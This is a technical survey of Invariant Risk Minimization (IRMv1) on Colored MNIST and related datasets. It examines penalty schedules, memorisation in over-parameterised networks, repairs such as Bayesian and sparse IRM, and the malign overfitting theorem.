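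Krueger and colleagues noticed that the original experiments had tuned their settings on the test environment, and they printed their own Colored MNIST results struck through because they had inherited those settings. The 66.1% therefore shows what IRMv1 can reach with well-chosen settings, which someone without access to the test environment might not find. When Krueger and colleagues instead chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, in the DomainBed benchmark suite, ERM, IRM and their own method all scored about 52% on its version of Colored MNIST. DomainBed averages over the choice of test environment, so this score is not directly comparable with 66.1%. Choosing settings on held-out training data works against IRMv1, because a network that uses colour scores up to 85% on that data and an invariant one at most 75%.

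### The training schedule

The formula for IRMv1 has a fixed λ, but the released code changes λ during training. Training runs for 501 steps, each using all the training images. For the first 190 steps, λ is 1. At the ERM solution for colour alone, the penalty is under 2% of the loss, so this warm-up is almost ordinary training. At step 190, λ jumps to a value on the order of 100,000 and stays there. Choe and colleagues used a smaller increase, from 1 to 10,000 after 100 steps, and ended training at step 500.

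The code also adds weight decay, with a coefficient of about 0.001, throughout the run. After the jump, it divides the whole objective by λ to keep the gradients in a reasonable range. The penalty then has a weight of 1, while the ordinary loss and the weight decay have weights about 100,000 times smaller than before.

The effect of this division depends on the optimiser. The code uses Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. With Adam's usual settings, the average covers roughly a thousand steps, longer than the whole run, so after the jump it still reflects the large gradients of the warm-up. But the division has shrunk the gradient of the ordinary loss by a factor of about 100,000. If that gradient would otherwise have stayed about the same size, the remaining 311 steps together train the network on the ordinary loss less than a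 single warm-up step does. From step 190 onwards, the code therefore comes close to minimising the penalty alone, starting from a network that ERM has partly trained.

The linear example in the appendix of the original paper also weights the penalty far more heavily than the squared error, multiplying the error by 0.00001 and leaving the penalty unscaled. It uses these weights for all 50,000 steps, with no warm-up.

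### What prevents the overfitting

The best evidence that IRMv1 training reduces memorisation comes from a variant in which Choe and colleagues weakened the colour cue. Colour agreed with the label 55% of the time in one training environment and 65% in the other, while shape still agreed 75% of the time. The best rule therefore follows shape, and no network can be expected to exceed 75% training accuracy without memorising labels. ERM reached 81.5% in training, so it had memorised many labels, and 61.6% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 74.0% in training and 71.6% in the test environment, the same test accuracy as the greyscale network. Both methods ran for 500 steps with the same weight decay.

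Weight decay cannot explain this difference, since the ERM network also used it. In the IRMv1 run, weight decay had almost no direct effect after the jump, because the code then divided both the weight decay term and the ordinary loss by λ.

The effects of the penalty and of dividing the loss are harder to separate, because ERM runs have neither. If a network were trained normally for the warm-up and its loss were then divided by λ without adding a penalty, it would still rely on colour about as much as it did at the end of the warm-up, and it would memorise hardly anything more. The rise in test accuracy from about 15% to 66% on the original dataset is therefore good evidence that the penalty changes which features the network uses. The absence of memorisation is much weaker evidence about the penalty, because dividing the loss would also produce it. Neither Arjovsky and colleagues nor Choe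 and colleagues report a run with the divided loss but no penalty, or one with the penalty but no weight decay.

The effect of longer training is also untested on the original two-label task with 25% noise, although Choe and colleagues trained some variants for longer. In 500 steps, ERM has time to memorise only a few per cent of the labels, so these experiments don't show how the penalty would perform over a run long enough to memorise them all. Lin and colleagues found that IRM methods deteriorate significantly with a slightly larger network or less training data, both of which make memorisation easier.

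Krueger and colleagues isolated the form of the penalty by replacing the IRMv1 term with the variance of the losses across environments, a method they call V-REx, and changing no other setting. Test accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 66.9% for IRMv1. Minimising the loss of the worse environment, with no extrapolation beyond the training environments, gave only 22.3%. The gradient in the IRMv1 formula is not essential on this dataset, because another penalty that detects the difference between the environments does about as well on the same schedule.

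### When to raise the penalty

The timing of the jump has had more attention. An appendix to the 2020 version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls the schedule critical. It advises raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit the training data, at around 100 epochs, and reports worse results from an exponential-decay schedule. In this code, an epoch (one pass through the data) is one step.

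This advice fits how the penalty works. If the penalty is applied much earlier, the network may not yet have learned to recognise shape, so it cannot use shape instead when the penalty discourages reliance on colour. If it is applied much later, the network has memorised many of the flipped labels, and the errors that reveal the difference between the environments are disappearing. On this account, the penalty depends on being applied before overfitting has gone far, and is not mainly a cure for it.

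*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation, started with λ at zero and raised it slowly from epoch to epoch. After much tuning, it reached over 70% accuracy in training and over 60% in the test environment. A sudden jump in λ is therefore unnecessary. Its developer considers starting training as ERM most important.

Training in the same project failed in two ways. When the penalty was too light, the network behaved like one trained with ERM and scored about 10% in the test environment. The most common failure came from too heavy a penalty, which made the network give the same output for every image and stay at 50% in all environments. This resembles the trap near zero output in the one-number model, and Chen and colleagues' theorem on convolutional networks concerns the same problem.

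Sampling noise makes the trap deeper. In the earlier one-number calculation, with 25,000 images in each environment, an output near zero typically beats using shape once λ exceeds about 29,000, and the released λ is above that. A real network has more ways to reduce the penalty than a model with one number, so this threshold is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that IRMv1's success on this dataset may depend on where the warm-up leaves the network, as well as on where the objective is lowest.

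Results also varied considerably with the random seed. The developer stopped training once accuracy was acceptable in every environment, including the test environment. In the project's notes, the developer acknowledges that this is poor practice, but says the training environments alone gave no principled way to decide when to stop. The developer suggests keeping a separate environment for that purpose.

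IRMv1 seems to fail under any schedule if the mix of inputs also differs sharply between environments. Krueger and colleagues made variants of Colored MNIST whose training environments contained different proportions of the two classes, of particular digits, or of different versions of each colour. They tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At the most severe imbalances, IRMv1 never beat chance, while V-REx did in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the variant.

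### Unstable shapes, more classes and text

Choe and colleagues also tested IRMv1 when shape is not a perfectly stable predictor of the label. They gave the two training environments different rates of label noise, averaging 25%, and kept colour as in the original dataset. With a difference of 5 percentage points in noise, IRMv1 reached 70.4% accuracy in the test environment. At 10 points, which is also the difference in colour between the environments, its accuracy was close to 50%. With larger differences it fell towards the accuracy of ERM, as the network came to rely on colour. Under the penalty, the network thus relied more on whichever feature varied less between environments, and it shifted nearly smoothly from shape to colour as the difference in noise grew.

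IRMv1 was less effective with more classes. Choe and colleagues divided the digits into five classes and then ten, with a separate colour for each class, and penalised the gradient with respect to a separate scale for each logit. IRMv1 reached a test accuracy of 62.0% with five classes and 58.6% with ten, compared with about 40% for ERM and 72% for greyscale networks. The IRMv1 networks' training accuracy was over 82%, which is higher than shape alone allows, so they must still have been using colour, memorising labels, or both.

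Adding environments made little difference. With the colour-swapping probabilities spread evenly between 10% and 30%, test accuracy was 70.1% for two environments and 68.4% for ten.

A text version of the dataset helps to separate memorisation from reliance on a spurious cue, because it includes fresh examples from the training environments. Choe and colleagues took sentences labelled as positive or negative, flipped 25% of the labels, and ended each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark as the equivalent of colour. A small network trained with IRMv1 scored 57.7% and 62.1% on fresh sentences from the two training environments. It scored 61.4% where the punctuation was reversed, almost the same as a network trained on unaltered sentences. ERM scored 71.2%, 81.8% and 30.4% on the same three test sets. Its low score under reversal therefore comes mainly from relying on punctuation,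 since memorising training sentences would have hurt it on the other fresh sentences too. Choe and colleagues chose their settings using all three test sets, including the reversed one.

### Widening the gap between environments

Since IRMv1 relies on differences between the training environments, larger differences should help it. Choe and colleagues tested this by moving the two colour-swapping probabilities apart while keeping their average at 20%. IRMv1 did better than ERM with any gap, and better than chance from a gap of 5 percentage points. Its accuracy rose as the gap grew, and eventually came close to the 70.6% of a network trained on greyscale images.

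Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, found that a wider gap between the training environments also helped ERM. They kept the rate at which colour disagrees with the label at 10% in one training environment and raised it from 20% to 50% in the other. In the test environment, where the rate is 90%, ERM's accuracy rose from 28.3% to 49.5% and IRM's from 15.2% to 57.4%. They conclude that a large shift between training environments brings learned models closer to invariant prediction, whatever the training method.

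The gap itself cannot be the reason for ERM's result, though, because ERM uses only the pooled data. With two environments of equal size, the pooled relation between colour and label depends only on the average of the two probabilities. Zheng and Teng changed the probability in only one environment, which raised the average from 15% to 30%. Colour then agreed with the label only 70% of the time overall, less often than shape does, so ordinary training would favour shape more. Choe and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the average fixed. Zheng and Teng also prove bounds that link larger shifts to better predictors, but these bounds divide by the logarithm of one less than the number of environments, which is zero when there are two.

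IRM's improvement in the same experiment probably has both causes. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of images from the 10% environment, the IRM network's accuracy changed by 67 percentage points after training with the narrow gap, but by only 10 after training with the wide one. For ERM, the change fell from 55 points to 33. The wider gap thus reduced the IRM network's reliance on colour more than the ERM network's, as one would expect if the penalty was acting on the larger difference between environments.

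At the original gap, IRMv1 reached only 15.2% accuracy in Zheng and Teng's experiments, compared with 66% to 68% in earlier ones. V-REx also failed there, reaching 28.0%, although Krueger and colleagues had obtained 68.7% with it. The colour frequencies were the same, so the discrepancies most likely come from different training settings. The penalty schedule is an obvious candidate because the results are sensitive to λ and its timing.

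## Networks that fit every training example

The standard training runs on Colored MNIST end before a network can memorise many of the noisy labels. With more parameters, fewer images or a longer run, a network can fit every training label. Once it does, the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero whichever features the network uses, so IRMv1 favours an invariant network no more than ERM does. On some datasets, no learning rule can produce a linear classifier that fits every example with a margin and is also invariant, whatever the penalty.

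### Why the penalty stops separating good features from bad

Lin and colleagues consider a non-negative loss and a network with enough parameters to bring it to zero on a finite training set. At zero loss, no other classifier could do better in any environment, so the network meets the IRM constraint. Its total loss is also as low as possible, so it solves the IRM problem. For IRMv1, the loss is at its minimum with respect to the output scale, so its gradient with respect to that scale is zero. The penalty is therefore zero, and so is the whole objective, for every λ.

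This proof does not depend on the architecture, the number of environments or how much they differ. A network that classifies by shape and memorises the noisy labels is a solution, and so is one that classifies by colour and memorises the exceptions. If the two networks give the training images the same logits, they have the same penalty.

The proof does assume a loss of exactly zero, which cross-entropy never reaches with finite logits. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) cover losses that are merely small in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the training losses sum to at most $\delta$, they prove, then in every environment

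$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\le 2L_\Phi\,\delta,$$

where $L_\Phi$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the output scale changes. If the gradient were any larger, a single step against it would take the loss below zero.

$L_\Phi$ depends on the network, and for logistic loss it can be as large as a quarter of the mean squared logit. The bound still shrinks as a perfectly fitted network grows more confident, because the loss falls exponentially with the logits. If every example in an environment has a logit of 10 on the correct side, the loss is about 0.000045 and the penalty is at most 0.0023. The actual penalty is about 10,000 times smaller than this bound.

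Raising λ does not solve the problem. In the one-number model with perfect accuracy and λ = 10,000, the weighted penalty exceeds the ordinary loss until the logits reach about 14.6. But once the logits pass 1.28, the penalty falls as they grow, so minimising it only pushes them higher.

If the penalty does not determine which of these solutions training reaches, the training method may. In a dialogue in the original paper, Arjovsky and colleagues say that common training methods favour the zero-error solution with the smallest capacity, and that a spurious solution may need less capacity than the invariant one. They suggest that invariance could sometimes help with small datasets and over-parameterised models. They also argue that, where zero error is achievable, the best invariant predictor has zero error in every environment, so it makes sense to look for zero training error. However, a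 predictor with no errors on a finite training sample need not be invariant.

Qiao and Low analyse this preference for over-parameterised linear classifiers trained with ERM. Suppose that a spurious feature agrees with the true label with frequency $\gamma$, and that noise then flips a fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ labels. A classifier that uses the invariant feature has to memorise the examples with flipped labels, and one that uses the spurious feature has to memorise about $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more. Gradient descent tends towards weights with a small norm, so it tends to learn the spurious classifier if using the simpler feature reduces the norm by more than memorising the extra examples increases it. More label noise makes the spurious classifier more likely, because it reduces the number of extra examples.

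On Colored MNIST, shape compares even less favourably with colour. To fit every training example, a network that predicts from shape has to memorise 25% of the labels, while one that predicts from colour has to memorise only 15%.

### Less data and wider networks

Lin and colleagues trained networks with ERM on 5,000 or 10,000 Colored MNIST images and recorded the IRMv1 penalty without adding it to the loss. The penalty fell to near zero as the networks memorised the labels. This happened sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images. Even with the penalty near zero, swapping the colour of a test image changed the prediction for 70% to 80% of the images.

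They then trained with the penalty for 1,500 steps, about three times as long as the original run, setting λ to 10,000 from step 200. The table below gives accuracies in the test environment for networks with 390 units per hidden layer.

| Training images | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| ERM without the colour cue | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

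With 5,000 images, IRMv1 beats ERM by only five points. A network without the colour cue loses only about eight points over the same range, so a shortage of training digits cannot explain the small gap.

IRMv1 deteriorates well before the network fits every training example. With 10,000 images, its training accuracy was 86.4%, just above the 85% that colour alone can give. Most of the deterioration has already happened by the time the network reaches the perfect fit that the theorem describes.

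A small sample can also hurt IRMv1 without memorisation. Lin and colleagues fitted a linear regression model with four inputs, which cannot memorise hundreds of noisy examples. As the sample shrank from 5,000 to 500, IRMv1's squared error on shifted data rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while the error of a model without the spurious inputs stayed near 1. Sampling noise in the penalty is the likely cause, and it probably contributes to the decline on Colored MNIST too.

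Varying the network's width while keeping the data fixed is a cleaner test. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this with all 50,000 images in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*. IRMv1's test accuracy was 59.8% with 64 units per layer, peaked at 68.5% with 160, and fell to 60.2% with 640. Beyond the peak, training accuracy kept rising as test accuracy fell. With 20,000 images, test accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points between 160 and 640 units.

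These declines do not mean that every large network will memorise its data under IRMv1. Qiao and Low trained small convolutional networks for 20,000 steps on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, long enough for networks trained with ERM to memorise many of the noisy labels. Networks trained with a strong IRMv1 or V-REx penalty did not memorise them severely, although memorising everything would also have minimised the objective. The penalty can apparently keep a network away from solutions where the penalty would stop working, at least when training starts far from them and there are many images.

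The number of parameters matters less than whether the network memorises its training examples. Yoshida and Slavakis compared a network of 0.3 million parameters with ResNet-18, a standard image network of 11.7 million. With IRMv1, the small network reached 65.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST and ResNet-18 reached 64.7%. They used all the training images, set λ to one million, and chose their settings using held-out data from the test environment, all of which may have raised both accuracies.

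### Bayesian IRM and other repairs

Lin and colleagues propose to replace the single classifier in the penalty with a probability distribution over classifiers. Bayesian inference gives one distribution $q$ from the pooled data and another, $q^e$, from each environment's own data. With $R^e$ as the loss, their penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_e\Big(E_{w\sim q}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big]-E_{w\sim q^e}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big]\Big).$$

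The penalty measures how much an environment would gain from having its own distribution of classifiers rather than a shared one. If the features are invariant and there is plenty of data, the two distributions are nearly the same and the penalty is close to zero.

The simpler, practical version again uses an output scale as the classifier, but the scale is now random, with a mean of 1 and a variance the user chooses. A single gradient step on an environment's data gives the mean for that environment. Both distributions use the same random draws, so most of the sampling noise cancels in the subtraction.

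This penalty is approximately proportional to the square of a gradient averaged over many output scales, and that average does not vanish when the network fits every example. If every logit in a perfectly fitted environment is 10, and the scale is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, about one draw in 44 is negative and turns every correct answer into a confident mistake. A direct calculation gives an average gradient of about −0.30 and a square of 0.09, compared with 0.0000002 for the IRMv1 penalty. Larger logits increase the loss from these mistakes, so this penalty restrains the outputs of a network that has memorised its data.

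With 5,000 images, Bayesian IRM reached 60.0% in the test environment, where IRMv1 had reached 26.2%. Lin and colleagues also checked whether ordinary regularisation would do as well, using 10,000 images:

| Method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | none | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | 50.5% | 50.4% |
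| Bayesian IRM | 0.001 | 66.7% | 66.4% |

Stopping IRMv1 early helped a little, but its best result was only 50.7%. Bayesian IRM and IRMv1 with a weight decay of 0.01 had almost the same training accuracy but differed by 17 points in the test environment. Preventing memorisation is therefore not enough, and the Bayesian penalty must also have changed which features the network uses.

With 20,000 images, replacing the random scale with a fixed one lowered the accuracy of Bayesian IRM from 67.0% to 57.3%. Keeping the random scale but drawing it separately for the two distributions gave 63.9%. On a dataset that pastes handwritten digits next to small photographs, a ResNet-18 scored 59.3% with Bayesian IRM and 51.3% with IRMv1. A network trained without the misleading digits scored 83.7%, so Bayesian IRM left much of the problem unsolved. Bayesian IRM increased training time by about 50% for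 the small network and 10% for ResNet-18.

Zhou and colleagues keep the penalty unchanged and limit the network's capacity to memorise by allowing only a fixed number of non-zero weights throughout training. For a linear model, they prove that when there are more input features than training examples, using all the features brings the IRMv1 objective to zero. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, the model can reach zero without using any invariant features. Limiting the number of non-zero weights to the number of invariant features rules out such solutions with high probability, and the number of examples required grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

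On Colored MNIST with 640 units per layer, the sparsity limit raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 60.2% to 73.6%. A second network could recover an image's colour from the unrestricted network's features 89% of the time, but from the sparse network's features only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Yoshida and Slavakis base their remedy on a different diagnosis. They argue that IRMv1 depends too heavily on having varied environments, and that over-parameterisation makes this worse. Their bound alone does not establish that dependence, because it contains the training loss but no measure of how much the environments differ. Similar environments cause trouble because nearly the same output scale suits them all, so the penalty for relying on colour is small even when the network makes many mistakes.

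They borrow from V-REx the idea of extrapolating beyond the training environments. This requires a penalty that is an average over examples, so they square each example's gradient before averaging:

$$J_e=E\big[\,|\nabla_w \ell(w\cdot\Phi(x),y)|^2\,\big]\quad\text{at } w=1.$$

The first version of the method, mm-IRMv1, gives extra weight to the environment with the largest $J_e$ and can give the others negative weights. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, the penalty is twice the larger $J_e$ minus the smaller. In the second version, v-IRMv1, the penalty is the sum of the $J_e$ plus a multiple of their variance.

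Because $J_e$ squares each example's gradient before averaging, it equals the IRMv1 penalty plus the variance of the gradient across examples, so the gradients of correct and incorrect examples can no longer cancel. But if the labels are noisy, the variance is positive even for an ideal predictor. The shape cue is right 75% of the time, and at its best logit of 1.10 the IRMv1 penalty is zero but $J_e$ is about 0.23. The new penalties therefore push even an invariant predictor's outputs towards zero.

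The largest gains were in linear regressions with only ten coefficients. In one pair of environments, mm-IRMv1 reduced the error in the invariant coefficients by 72%, from 0.80 to 0.22, and the error in the spurious coefficients by 56%, from 0.46 to 0.21. With the two most similar environments, the reductions were 29% and 18%.

Gains with ResNet-18 were smaller. On Colored MNIST, accuracy rose from 64.7% with IRMv1 to 66.8% with mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% with v-IRMv1. Average accuracy over four image datasets was 68.2% with IRMv1, 68.0% with mm-IRMv1 and 69.3% with v-IRMv1. The average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy fell from 16.4 points to 15.2 with mm-IRMv1 and 16.1 with v-IRMv1, although neither version narrowed it on Colored MNIST. These figures come from three runs per method.

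During the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST, IRMv1's training penalty was closer to zero than either new method's, but IRMv1 did worse in the test environment. Yoshida and Slavakis take this as evidence that extrapolation stops the penalty from overfitting. But it cannot do so once the network fits every example. Their proof, applied to one example at a time, limits $J_e$ in the same way as the original penalty, so both new penalties also vanish as the losses approach zero, and any benefit has to come earlier in training.

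### When fitting the data rules out invariance

A better penalty may not be enough if fitting every training example is itself the problem, whatever the objective. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is the problem for linear classifiers on some datasets. The title plays on "benign overfitting", the common finding that models which fit every training example still do well on new data from the same source.

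The label $y$ in their model is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ dimensions:

$$x\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\big(y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal, and the orthogonal vector $\mu_s$ is the spurious signal. Only $\theta$ changes between environments. The spurious signal points towards the right label at $\theta=1$, is absent at $\theta=0$, and points towards the wrong label at $\theta=-1$. The two training environments have $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2 \neq 1$, and supply $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples respectively. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate for any $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$.

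The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the data with a normalised margin $\gamma>0$, meaning that every training example satisfies

$$\frac{y\langle w,x\rangle}{\|w\|}>\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}.$$

Dividing by $\|w\|$ makes the margin independent of the output scale, so multiplying all the logits by ten leaves it unchanged.

Let $N=N_1+N_2$. For any $N_1,N_2>65$, any $\gamma\le 1/(4\sqrt N)$, any target error $\epsilon>0$ and any $\theta_2>-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension $d>N$ for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

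- A two-stage method that does not fit every example finds a classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$.
- The plain average of $yx$ over the training data separates the data with a normalised margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any classifier that a learning rule derives from the data and that has a normalised margin above $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least $1/2$.

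So in the worst environment, every such classifier does no better than chance. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but the difficult dataset depends on the margin chosen. The condition on $\theta_2$ is also restrictive. With 800 and 100 examples and the largest margin the theorem allows, $\theta_2$ must be above about $-0.04$, which excludes a second environment where the spurious signal is clearly reversed.

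The proof starts from the error rate in environment $\theta$, which is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle+\theta\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If $w$ lines up with the spurious signal at least as much as with the invariant one, the numerator is zero or negative at $\theta=-1$, and the error rate there is at least $1/2$. It remains to show that a margin forces this to happen.

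In a very high dimension, any part of $w$ that is not a combination of the training examples is almost certainly nearly orthogonal to both signals, because the data are the learner's only source of information about their directions. We can therefore treat $w$ as a weighted sum of the examples, $\sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i$. The examples are also nearly orthogonal to one another, so each example's margin comes mostly from its own weight $\beta_i$. Fitting all $N_1$ examples from the first environment requires a total weight of order $N_1\gamma$ on them, and each adds some of $\mu_s$ to $w$. If the spurious signal is strong enough compared with the invariant one, it dominates $w$.

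When $\theta_2=0$, for example, the second environment's examples contain no spurious signal, so a classifier built from them alone would be nearly invariant. But it would not have memorised the first environment's examples, and memorising them brings the spurious signal back. The invariant classifier $w=\mu_c$ separates the data with a positive margin when $\epsilon$ is small enough, but no learning rule can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that do.

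The two-stage method avoids this problem by memorising first and enforcing invariance later on other data. It splits each environment's examples in half and averages $yx$ over the first half to get a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$. It then uses the second half to choose just two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, for the combination $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. This combination must give the positive examples the same average output in both environments, which forces $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$ close to zero and cancels the spurious signal. Two numbers are too few to memorise the second half, so the constraint still restricts the classifier.

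### IRMv1 and large margins

The theorem would not apply to IRMv1 if the penalty led to classifiers with tiny margins. Wald and colleagues rule this out in an appendix for linear classifiers on separable data. They add weight decay with coefficient $\lambda_2$ to the IRMv1 objective and use a loss with an exponential tail, such as logistic loss. As $\lambda_2$ goes to zero, the direction of the best classifier can converge only to one with the largest possible margin.

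When every example is on the correct side of the decision boundary, both the loss and the penalty depend mainly on the example closest to the boundary, and both shrink exponentially as that example moves away from it. If one direction has a larger margin than another, it has a smaller loss and a smaller penalty at a large enough scale, so ERM and the penalty both favour it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the penalty restrains outputs. In the same proof, the norm of the best classifier goes to infinity as $\lambda_2$ goes to zero, so weight decay is the only term that keeps the logits finite. The proof describes the minimum of the IRMv1 objective but does not establish that training reaches it, since the objective is not convex. In simulations without weight decay, though, IRMv1 ended very close to the maximum-margin classifier.

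Those simulations used $\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=0$, 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other. Wald and colleagues trained linear models with ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods for making models robust across environments (MMD, CORAL and GroupDRO), and compared them with the two-stage method. In low dimensions, where the models could not fit every training example, the methods designed for invariance had much better robust accuracy than ERM. In higher dimensions, every method except the two-stage one fitted all the training examples, and the advantage over ERM disappeared. IRMv1 performed almost the same as ERM. MMD and CORAL also failed: they did not maximise the margin, but they still separated the data with a clear margin.

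Their other experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. A fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18 turned each of the 4,795 training images into 512 numbers, and a random non-linear layer turned those into between 50 and 2,500 features. Training adjusted only a linear classifier on top. The experiment did not test IRMv1, because its penalty was MinDiff. This is a fairness penalty that here aims to equalise how often the classifier misses waterbirds on the two backgrounds.

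With few features, the MinDiff penalty narrowed the difference in miss rates between backgrounds. From about 1,000 features onwards, the classifier fitted every training image and the penalty had no useful effect. In the two-stage version, the same penalty narrowed the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Wald and colleagues prove their theorem for linear classifiers, and even on Waterbirds the part they trained was linear. They believe the theorem can be extended to non-linear classifiers but leave this to future work. The margin result may be easier to extend. It relies on every output scaling by the same factor when the weights are scaled, and a ReLU network without bias terms has a similar property.

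The impossibility result does not extend directly to non-linear networks, because a sufficiently flexible model can fit an example without changing its predictions on other inputs. On the same Gaussian data, a non-linear learner could run the two-stage method and then store each training label as an exception that applies only to that exact input. It would fit every training example and still be nearly invariant on fresh data. Wald and colleagues require a margin, normalised by $\|w\|$, to exclude such cases, but this normalisation has no single agreed equivalent for deep networks. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks memorise in this harmless way or also rely on spurious features. On Colored MNIST, the colour-swapping tests of Lin and colleagues suggest that they also rely on colour.

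The proof that the penalty vanishes needs no such extension, because it already covers every architecture. The penalty would be zero for both the network with stored exceptions and a network that relies on colour. One way to keep the penalty informative is to compute it on held-out examples, as in the second stage of the method above, because a network that has memorised its training data still makes mistakes on those.

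## A two-layer convolutional network trained under a heavy penalty

A network can bring the IRMv1 penalty close to zero either by fitting every training example or by learning nothing and outputting zero for every input. Chen and colleagues analysed how training gets stuck near zero output, and how training first without the penalty can prevent this. Most of their proofs assume a linear activation, so they apply to a simpler model than a typical convolutional network.

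### The data and the network

Each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and two patches, which stand for two regions of an image. One patch contains both features:

$$x_1 = y\,r\,v_1 + y\,s_e\,v_2.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The random sign $r$ is $-1$ with probability $\alpha$, and $s_e$ is $-1$ with probability $\beta_e$. The feature $v_1$ is invariant because $\alpha$ is the same in every environment, while $v_2$ is spurious because $\beta_e$ varies. The other patch, $x_2$, is Gaussian noise perpendicular to both features. In the main case, $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta_e$ is 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. These are the error rates of shape and colour in Colored MNIST, so we can call $v_1$ "shape" and $v_2$ "colour".

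The network has $2m$ filters, each a vector of weights that multiplies both patches. Half of them add to the logit and half subtract from it:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=\pm1}\frac{j}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big[\psi(w_{j,r}\cdot x_1)+\psi(w_{j,r}\cdot x_2)\big],$$

where $\psi$ is the activation function and $r$ now numbers the filters. Training changes only the filters, which start at small random values with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The second layer keeps its weights of $\pm1/m$ throughout.

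The analysis splits each filter at time $t$ into its starting value and three learned parts:

$$w_{j,r}(t)=w_{j,r}(0)+j\,\gamma^{\text{inv}}_{j,r}v_1+j\,\gamma^{\text{spu}}_{j,r}v_2+\sum_i\rho_{j,r,i}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

The coefficients $\gamma^{\text{inv}}$ and $\gamma^{\text{spu}}$ measure how strongly the filter has learned shape and colour, respectively. Each $\rho_i$ measures how strongly the filter has memorised $\xi_i$, the noise patch of training example $i$.

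With a linear activation, $\psi(x)=x$, every filter's $\gamma$ coefficients receive the same updates. Apart from the noise and the starting weights, the network then reduces to two logits, $a$ for shape and $b$ for colour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this version amounts to a linear model with its weights written differently.

### Ordinary training learns both features

Theorem 4.1 concerns ERM with a linear activation. It assumes that both features predict the label correctly more than half the time and that colour is more reliable on average. With enough data, weak noise and a suitable step size, both coefficients converge, and the colour coefficient grows more than the shape coefficient at every step. Longer training runs require weaker noise.

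We prove this by sorting the examples according to whether shape and colour point to the same label. Where they agree, the logit depends only on $a+b$, and where they disagree, only on $b-a$. Training therefore splits into two problems with one unknown each. With the frequencies above and unlimited data, $a+b$ settles at $\ln 17$ and $b-a$ at $\ln(17/9)$, which gives shape a logit of 1.10 and colour a logit of 1.73.

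ERM thus learns shape even though it favours colour. Chen and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that fitting a new final classifier on unbiased data can make an ERM-trained network far more robust. The network has already learned the useful feature, so only that feature's weight in the output needs correcting.

### A heavy penalty disappears before the network learns

Theorem 4.2 describes training with a large $\lambda$ from small random weights. As before, $D_e$ is the derivative of environment $e$'s loss with respect to the output scale. For any small tolerance $\epsilon$, training brings the vector of these derivatives below $\epsilon$ in a time of order

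$$\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\eta\,\lambda\,\lambda_0},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_0$ is a constant that depends on the environments. At that time, both feature coefficients are still close to zero.

This is the trap near zero output that appeared in the one-number model. Tiny weights produce tiny outputs, so a very small change that shrinks the outputs removes the penalty without first raising it, while reaching the invariant predictor means passing through a region of higher penalty. For a network that uses shape alone, the penalty in that region peaks at about 0.0041 in each environment. At $\lambda=10^8$, the weight in Chen and colleagues' simulations, that peak adds about 400,000 to each environment's objective, while learning shape would lower the loss by only 0.13.

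The penalty still favours shape, the right feature, over colour. Near zero, where a low-order expansion of the penalty is accurate, the stationary point with unlimited data has a shape logit of $2/\lambda$ and a colour logit of zero. But at $\lambda=10^8$ the shape logit is only $2\times10^{-8}$, which is too small to be useful for prediction.

The proof tracks how fast the derivatives $D_e$ decay. The rate depends on a matrix that describes how a change in the weights affects several environments' derivatives at once, and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix at the start. When $\lambda$ is large, the derivatives decay so fast that the weights barely move. The matrix therefore stays nearly constant, which keeps the decay fast.

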